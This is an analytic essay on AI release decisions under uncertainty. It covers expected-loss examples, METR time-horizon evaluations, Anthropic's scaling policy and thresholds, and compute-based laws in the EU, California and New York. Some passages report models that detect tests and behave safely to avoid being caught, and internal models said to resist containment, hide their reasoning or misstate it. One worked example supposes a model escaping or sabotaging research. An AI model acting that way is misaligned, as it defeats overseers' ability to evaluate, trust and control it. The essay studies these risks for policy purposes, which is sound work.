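No real test is conclusive. The earlier test, with alarm rates of 80% and 10%, is worth nothing when p is 5%. An alarm raises p to just under 30% and a quiet result lowers it to about 1.2%, but stronger safeguards are the best choice in both cases. The test is most useful when p is 30%, where she would hold the model back after an alarm and add safeguards otherwise. This reduces her expected loss by 14.7, from 40 to 25.3.

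A two-week delay for this test is worthwhile only if p is between about 22% and 41%, and a three-week delay never is. A developer who waits two weeks when she shouldn't can end up worse off by as much as 10, compared with at most 4.7 if she skips the test when she should run it. If she can't narrow her range for p and wants to minimize her worst-case regret, she should therefore skip the test, even though she would have run it if it had been perfect.

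Models that recognise tests make this worse. Suppose that half of the dangerous models the test would have caught detect it and act safely, so that it catches only 40% of dangerous models. The most the test can save then falls to 6.3, which would justify waiting little more than a week. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release results don't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. The developer can't fix that by running the same test for longer.

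METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for its assessment and relied mainly on information from the company (METR, 2026). When METR (2026) earlier ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model did too well for the tasks to establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

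### A measurement near the limit of its tests

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers give each model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. A model with a time horizon of eight hours can't necessarily do a professional's daily work, because the tasks are tidier than most jobs and need less background knowledge. The time horizon also doesn't directly measure a model's ability in biology.

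In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months earlier, had an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why these intervals are so wide. METR's collection has few very long tasks, researchers have often had to guess how long those take a person, and a model that can do nearly all of the tasks is hard to distinguish from a stronger one.

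METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" was far more useful than no estimate, although 16 hours was not a guaranteed minimum, since the interval went down to 8.5. If a company's policy had required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of eight hours, the company would not have needed a better measurement, because the whole interval was above that threshold. With a threshold of 24 hours, the estimate could not have settled whether the safeguards were required, and METR would have needed harder tasks rather than more runs of the old ones.

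### Results that arrive late

A time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. In theory they take a day, but in practice METR needs at least one to two weeks, because equipment and tasks break down and people have to check whether the model cheated. Publication can take longer. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, but METR did not publish them until 9 November (METR, 2026). By then it had already published a fuller assessment based on much more internal information.

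Delays like these matter more when models improve quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, by the end of a six-month study of the best models available at its start, newer models will be able to do tasks about 3.2 times as long (2^(6/3.6)).

The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error of that size would put the six-month growth factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons were much less stable, and counting people's failed attempts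 raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time too.

Tripling the length of tasks that AI can complete does not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's models are well past that range, so a threefold increase now probably means a larger gain in ability than it did when models could complete only three-minute tasks.

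Fast progress affects developers and regulators differently. The developer is asking about one finished model, whose abilities change little during testing, although better software tools can bring out more of them. A six-month study could therefore answer her question, if she still wanted to release the model by then. For a regulator writing a rule for all new models, the same study would cover models that many people had stopped using. Studies of things that change more slowly, such as how criminals obtain materials, would stay useful for longer.

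Repeated delays can also lead a developer to wait too long. Suppose the perfect test was due in two weeks and the laboratory then asks for two more. The developer cannot recover the 10 units she has already lost by waiting, so she should compare the next 10 with a saving of at least 13, and wait again. If the laboratory makes the same request every fortnight, she could hold the model back for months, although she would never have agreed to a six-week test. To avoid this, she should treat each overrun as evidence that the laboratory may be late again. If she gives the next fortnight only a one in three chance of producing a result, she can expect it to save at most a third of 28, or about 9. That is less than the 10 she would lose, so she should stop waiting.

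### Keeping options open

A developer who can reverse her decision later has less need to wait. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point about developing natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). People who leave a valley wild this year can still build on it next year, but if they build now and then learn that they valued the wild valley more, they can't get it back. The reversible choice therefore has extra value when better information may arrive, which economists call option value. Arrow and Fisher showed that this value exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk and maximises expected benefits.

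In AI, the clearest contrast is between access that a company can revoke and published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company. Bengio and colleagues write that publishing weights has large benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. They also point out that nobody can recall published weights, users can remove safeguards more easily, and misuse is harder to trace.

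Suppose the developer can either publish the weights today or first run the model on her own servers and publish later if all goes well. If the model is harmless, waiting loses 5 because outside researchers get the weights late. If it is dangerous, publishing today causes the full harm of 1000. Running it on her own servers lets her notice the misuse after a tenth of that harm and withdraw the model, for a total loss of 140, of which 100 is from the misuse and 40 is from the withdrawal.

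- Publish now: 1000p
- Own servers first: 5 × (1 − p) + 140p = 5 + 135p

The slower route is better whenever p is above about 0.6%, but only because she can learn and withdraw. If she could do neither, she would lose 1000 on either route with a dangerous model, and she would lose 5 more on the slower route with a harmless one. Publishing at once would then be at least as good at every p.

The result holds up fairly well if she is slow to notice harm. If half the harm happens before she withdraws the model, the break-even probability rises only to about 1.1%. But if the danger is a single catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered disease, there may be no early harm to notice, and the ability to revoke access is then worth much less than it seems. She must also be willing to withdraw the model, which becomes harder once customers depend on it and keeping it available becomes the default.

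Caution does not always keep more options open. If people die because a model was held back, releasing it a year later won't bring them back. Laws are also hard to repeal, so acting early can entrench a poor rule, which is the first half of the evidence dilemma. A legislature worried about this could give the rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it has worked.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

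Governments can also get evidence sooner by requiring companies to produce it. This is central to a debate among AI researchers over how much proof a regulation needs. In the 2024 essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that setting too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight would still have about a 39% chance of surviving nine.

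Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think the same lack of understanding is a reason to adopt process rules, and they list 15 goals for them, including registration of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

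The worked example supports them. Suppose the developer bears all the losses from a delay but only a tenth of the harm, because most of the victims are strangers. Her expected losses are then 100p for the ordinary release, 10 + 10p for stronger safeguards and 40 for holding back. With the perfect test, she would choose the ordinary release if the model is harmless and stronger safeguards if it is dangerous, for an expected loss of 20p. The test can reduce her expected loss by at most about 8.9, when p is about 11%. A two-week delay adds 10 to her losses, so she will skip the test at every p, even though it is worth running for p from 5% to 50% when everyone's losses are counted.

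A decision-maker may also avoid gathering evidence because others could use it against her. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since a document that describes a risk can help the other side in court. Good's theorem does not apply when others can punish the decision-maker for what she learns.

Their historical argument is weaker. They compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". But people remember these cases because the alarm was justified. To judge how often waiting is a mistake, we would also need to count the alarms that proved unfounded. They also object that five of the 2024 essay's authors had industry ties that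 it did not disclose. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the proposed standard is wrong.

Process rules have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration, but an independent risk assessment could delay a launch by weeks. They reply that the leading companies have already promised to meet the most burdensome requirements on their list, but that is less help to a smaller company that has promised nothing. Each requirement should also pass the test in Good's theorem, that some possible finding would change what somebody does. Incident reports could easily pass, but records of how much computing power a company uses would pass only if a regulator had some plan for using them.

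The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. The 2024 essay also called for a registry, monitoring and incident reports, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no specific role in them. Bommasani and 19 colleagues followed it in 2025 with *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a *Science* article arguing that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it. That is very close to what their critics had asked for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommended independent assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which are among the 15 goals.

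They still disagree about what to do about substantive limits while the evidence is coming in. The 2024 essay proposed a blueprint for matching policy responses to different conditions, but Casper and colleagues found this and its other milestones too vague to tell when they had been met. The blueprint would be much more useful if it named specific test results and the rule each would trigger. Otherwise, opponents of a limit can respond to every new finding by asking for another study, and supporters can call any finding sufficient.

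## How AI companies have decided before the evidence was in

Several AI companies have promised that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, they will apply certain safeguards before releasing it, and in some cases before training it further. People in the field call these promises if-then commitments, and they call the level of ability that triggers one a capability threshold. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy around such commitments in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, as Anthropic (2026) recalls in its announcement of the policy's third version. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued for if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

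Someone who expects a dangerous model next year and someone who expects none for twenty years can both accept such a promise, because it requires little until the ability appears. But they have to be able to tell when it has appeared, which has turned out to be hard.

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 all its models had the basic set, ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 is stricter and guards mainly against the theft of a model's weights and the use of a model to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic explained that month that a model needed ASL-3 if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below. An inconclusive test therefore led to stronger safeguards, whereas it would have led to release under ASL-2 if the policy had required proof that the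 model was dangerous.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that later models might. Anthropic wanted to practise using the safeguards before they became necessary, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold.

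The new protections included classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of information about weapons. Early tests suggested the classifiers would make the safeguards much harder to get around while adding only "moderate compute overhead". Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave its computers, so a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as a model's weights.

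Anthropic gave no probability or range, and outsiders can't tell whether its staff had formed one. It did firmly judge that the model needed nothing stronger than ASL-3. The developer in the worked example would be in a similar position if she were sure that p was no higher than 20% but could not say whether it was 0.1% or 15%. For a range of 0.1% to 20%, the worst-case regret is 9.1 for stronger safeguards, 39 for holding back and 170 for an ordinary release. The safeguards also do best under the worst-case loss rule, with an expected loss of at most 30, compared with 40 for holding back. Levi's rule would have permitted an ordinary release as well. Anthropic's choice is therefore similar to the one the two cautious rules recommend, and the developer could defend that choice without a more precise estimate.

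Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and complete tasks for its user. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), which describes the system's tests and safeguards, OpenAI said it would treat the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of this, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution. It therefore raised the risk rating that the 2025 survey had asked about without having established that the system was dangerous.

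Neither company's statement shows that it was right to release its model. "No definitive evidence" could describe a p of 5%, at which stronger safeguards are best in the worked example, or a p of 60%, at which the developer should hold the model back. Activating safeguards as a precaution is a good response to uncertainty about whether they are needed. But the companies also had to judge that the remaining danger was acceptable, which required at least an upper limit on p.

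### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026 Anthropic had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, and it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model can know a lot of biology without being much help to someone trying to make a weapon.

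Anthropic then supported a long wet-lab trial, with real biological materials. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. METR's time horizons have a related weakness, since they become unreliable for the models people most want to measure.

Anthropic kept to the precautionary approach for its own models and says the burden was manageable. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to require the same safeguards. This mostly failed, and Anthropic says the reason was that its own uncertainty left it with only a weak case.

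In the worked example, the same evidence can be enough for one company and too little for another. Suppose it leaves p anywhere between 2% and 15%. A developer who counts the full harm of 1000 should add the safeguards, since they are worth adding whenever p is above 1.1%. A rival who counts only a tenth of the harm breaks even at about 11%, which is inside the range, so the evidence doesn't settle its decision. A government that puts the burden of proof on supporters of regulation might also want more evidence.

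Anthropic could have strengthened its case by publishing a range of probabilities. A legislator who hears that a company "has not determined" whether its model is dangerous can't compare that with any break-even probability. A range of 2% to 15% would show her that the safeguards were worthwhile if she counted all the harm. Even so, it might not have changed the law. Anthropic also points to a political climate hostile to regulation, and a legislator could reasonably suspect a company of wanting rules that would burden its competitors.

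### Looser commitments

Anthropic also revised its policy because it had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined and came to think that it might be unable to meet them alone. It cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes the security needed against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

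The third version of the policy instead separates the measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do from more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt on its own. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat these goals as hard commitments.

Critics saw this as a retreat. Billy Perrigo's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), in *TIME*, reported that the company had abandoned its 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Perrigo that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. This is a serious objection to replacing a threshold with a general assessment of risk, because a company that finds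 each new model only slightly more dangerous than the last may never feel obliged to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, defends the change as a response to competition. It argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, also defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), saying that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He adds that Anthropic had always been free to revise its promises, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

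Karnofsky's second point weakens the criticism somewhat, because the public loses less when a company gives up a promise that it could always revise. But the old promise still had some value, since anyone could see when the company changed it and the company had to explain why.

Like other arguments from competition, this one depends on a forecast about rivals. Anthropic concedes the situation it fears has not yet arisen, but calls it "likely enough that we want to prepare for it". So the company loosened its commitments partly because of a probability it did not state, while saying it could not determine how dangerous its own models were.

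Some if-then commitments remain. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that reaches the policy's threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since the leading companies are usually close together, Anthropic may rarely have the evidence that would require a delay. The company must also say openly when it considers a model's risk significant, even if competitors' models are just as risky. If it relies heavily on the comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and the independent trust that helps oversee the company must both approve.

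### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's next difficult decision concerned AI that speeds up the development of better AI. In February 2026, in its first risk report under the new policy, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field.

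Anthropic changed the threshold before its next report, as the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August record. Under the July policy, the company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it met if AI dramatically accelerates progress, which requires three things:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI.
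- It must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. The policy gives the example of a company that normally uses three times as much computing power each year and uses it three times as efficiently, a combined ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the company would make an 81-fold improvement in a year, because 9 × 9 = 81. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, since they might still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

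A rule based on expectations can take effect earlier than one that waits for observations. But "expect" has more than one meaning, and the policy doesn't specify which one applies. Suppose Anthropic's forecasters see a 40% chance that progress next year will be four times as fast as normal and a 60% chance that it will be normal. Their average forecast is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1, or 2.2 times the normal rate, which is more than a doubling, but they also think that progress probably won't speed up at all. Someone has to decide how much certainty is enough, as Rudner argued about scientists who accept a hypothesis. Anthropic could settle this by naming a probability, which should be well below 50% if the extra safeguards would be little burden.

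### Less than a factor of two

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research, but by less than a factor of 2. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, which METR was allowed to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

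METR used the figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, measures that change before finished models improve, implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because "less than a factor of 2" could equally describe 1.2, and a reader who took it that way would have thought the threshold was still some distance off. Anthropic had a credence and an estimate, but published only that the estimate was below the threshold. If it decided on that basis, its approach resembled comparing a best guess with a threshold and ignoring the uncertainty around the guess.

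On 5 November METR published two reports on the subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

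The other report was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. One piece of evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa reports that other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's best guess was that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though it called that judgement substantially uncertain.

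The ranges all include 2, so more careful measurement could not have settled which side of the line Anthropic was on. People who read the same evidence also reached different conclusions. After reading her colleagues' report, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

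### A forecast used but withheld

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had to describe the risks to investors. Zinner compared successive versions of its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

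The day before, Anthropic had said in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are consistent, because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic had a good reason to act on a forecast. The acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025, and METR published its measurement 13 months later. At twice the old pace, a company makes more than two years' worth of progress in that time. If Anthropic had waited for conclusive measurements, it would have applied the threshold to models it had already replaced.

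But Anthropic did not publish the forecast. Zinner notes that the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model, but it lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing. These may not be the forecasts Anthropic used for its decision. Since Anthropic had a forecast and acted on it, this case doesn't support the claim that nobody can estimate where AI is going.

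Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive, Brinsa reports. This is a reasonable defence of withholding training methods or the results of unfinished models, particularly for a company worried about the pace of AI development, but a much weaker one for withholding a probability. If Anthropic had said that it saw a 70% chance of a doubling by the middle of 2027, a rival would have learned very little about how to achieve one. Anthropic also let METR publish a best guess of about 2 and a range of 1.3 to 3, so it evidently thought figures that detailed were safe to release.

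METR's access makes up for some of this. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed researchers and saw scores for unreleased models. They could report their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists reasons to limit that reliance, including that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and that METR admitted it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. Mowshowitz thinks the redactions were acceptable in exchange for the report, but wants Congress to see the full version.

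The declaration had fewer consequences than an outsider might expect. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, record and analyse all its critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review, but it does not promise to stop training. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether a declaration about future models triggers that requirement. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, offered shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each.

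A company can be more honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold when the consequences of crossing it are mild. If crossing it meant halting development, managers would have a strong reason to keep saying that 1.97 is below a threshold of 2. But a threshold with mild consequences also protects people less, and the industry-wide measures that Anthropic thinks are needed for models that cross it are still only recommendations.

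### The cost of safeguards

Anthropic says the cost to the company of applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 was reasonable, but warns that the cost of higher levels may not be. The worked example shows why cost matters so much to a developer who won't estimate p. The table varies the cost of stronger safeguards, assuming they still prevent nine tenths of the harm, and shows which options could be best for a developer who knows only that p is between 2% and 15%.

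| Cost of safeguards | Values of p for which they are best | Options that could be best between 2% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% to 38% | Stronger safeguards |
| 10 | 1.1% to 30% | Stronger safeguards |
| 20 | 2.2% to 20% | Ordinary release, stronger safeguards |
| 30 | 3.3% to 10% | Ordinary release, stronger safeguards, holding back |
| 40 | None | Ordinary release, holding back |

If the safeguards cost 10, she can add them without narrowing her range for p. If they cost 30, she needs to know whether p is nearer 2%, 5% or 15%. If they cost more than 36, they are never the best option, and she must choose between releasing the model without them and holding it back. Those two options are equally good when p is 4%, which is inside her range.

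Cheap safeguards cause the same problem if they are ineffective. If they cost 10 but prevent only half the harm, they are the best option only when p is between 2% and 6%. If they prevent only a fifth of it, they are never the best option. So a precautionary activation can replace an estimate only if safeguards are both cheap and effective.

A developer can still act without an estimate by holding the model back, since the loss is 40 whatever p is. But a company is much less likely to give up a product than to pay for some extra computing, especially if its only reason is that its tests were inconclusive. Its competitors, investors and customers will want to know how likely the danger is.

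### Models that stay inside the company

Companies may already be facing this choice. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, which it called "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best released model. It did not plan to release Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but was not slowing development in general. A company can have many reasons for not releasing a model, so this decision alone doesn't show that Anthropic thought Model 2 was too dangerous to release.

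Three months later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

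Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are in companies with thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But several had direct knowledge of the models, and they describe safeguards that don't work, which more spending might not fix. If they are correct, the companies can't repeat what they did with Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

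Anthropic's objection means that a company can't avoid estimating p by holding the model back. In the example, holding back had the same expected loss at every p only on the assumption that a model nobody outside the company could use would do no harm. Suppose instead that the company uses the model for its own research and recovers some of the benefits, so that it loses 25 if the model is harmless. A dangerous model could still escape, sabotage the company's work or help to train a worse successor, which would add a loss of 300. The expected loss from internal use is then 25 + 300p, compared with 40 for shutting the model down completely, so internal use is better only if p is below 5%.

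An employee who calls a model too unsafe to release and an executive who wants to keep using it internally could therefore agree about the release but disagree about p. They could find out by each saying whether they put p above or below 5%. If the employee puts p at 20%, her estimate supports shutting the model down, and restricting it to internal use would not address her concern.

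## How lawmakers and regulators act without an agreed estimate

The employee and the executive disagree about one model, but a legislature has to write rules for every company's models, including ones nobody has trained yet, and its members are unlikely to agree on p for all of them. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have passed AI laws anyway. Some of their rules apply to any model that took a lot of computing power to train, whether or not it is dangerous. Others make companies assess the danger and publish their methods, call for companies to forecast their own progress, or let a regulator step in later.

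### Computing power as a proxy

Lawmakers and regulators usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for its ability. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Californian total includes operations used for later changes to a model as well as its original training.

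| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| What counts | Training and other work to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| Above the threshold | The Act presumes systemic risk, but the developer can contest this | The law applies |
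| Below the threshold | The European Commission can still designate the model, for example because of its test results or number of users | The law does not apply |

A developer can calculate this total before testing the model and predict it before training starts. The European version also splits the burden of proof, since the developer has to argue for an exception above the threshold and the Commission has to argue for one below it.

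Whoever sets the threshold at 10^26 operations is betting that models trained with less compute will not be dangerous enough to need the rule. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the figure "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the law might miss some powerful models. In the law's findings, the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025).

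Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. Legislators had reason to expect larger models. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below 10^26 but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quotes.

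Most of these models seem to fall outside SB 53 even when the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that its figures include this stage. A reply to backslashN points out that "most" still allows the largest Claude models to exceed the threshold. If one does, Anthropic must publish a safety framework, but the law's requirements for each new model would still not apply to the smaller ones. The European threshold probably covers many more of these models, because it is ten times lower and includes more of the computation.

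Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks it trains models more efficiently, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That expectation makes the recommendation more credible than most corporate advice on regulation.

A lower threshold would work for longer, but perhaps not much longer. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same ability, the rate in Anthropic's example of normal progress. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 2.1 years. To keep the threshold in the right place, lawmakers have to forecast efficiency, which is no easier than forecasting ability.

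A crude proxy does less damage if crossing its threshold triggers only a small burden. In the worked example, suppose an assessment costs 1 and reveals for certain whether a model has the dangerous ability. If it does, the developer adds stronger safeguards and the loss falls from 1000 to 110. Requiring the assessment is worthwhile when p is above 1/890, or about 0.11%, while requiring the safeguards without an assessment is worthwhile only when p is above 1.1%. Lawmakers can therefore defend a low compute threshold for requiring assessments, but they would need far more confidence in the threshold to use it to restrict models.

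### Duties to assess and disclose

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It sets no probability at which a developer must stop. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking its published commitments.

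New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to apply from January 2027. It is similar to California's law but allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally allows 15 days. The bill that the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. To enforce that ban, a regulator would have had to decide how probable the harm must be for the risk to count as unreasonable. Later amendments removed the ban, so regulators don't have to make that judgment, and the developer is left to decide whether the risk of its own model is acceptable.

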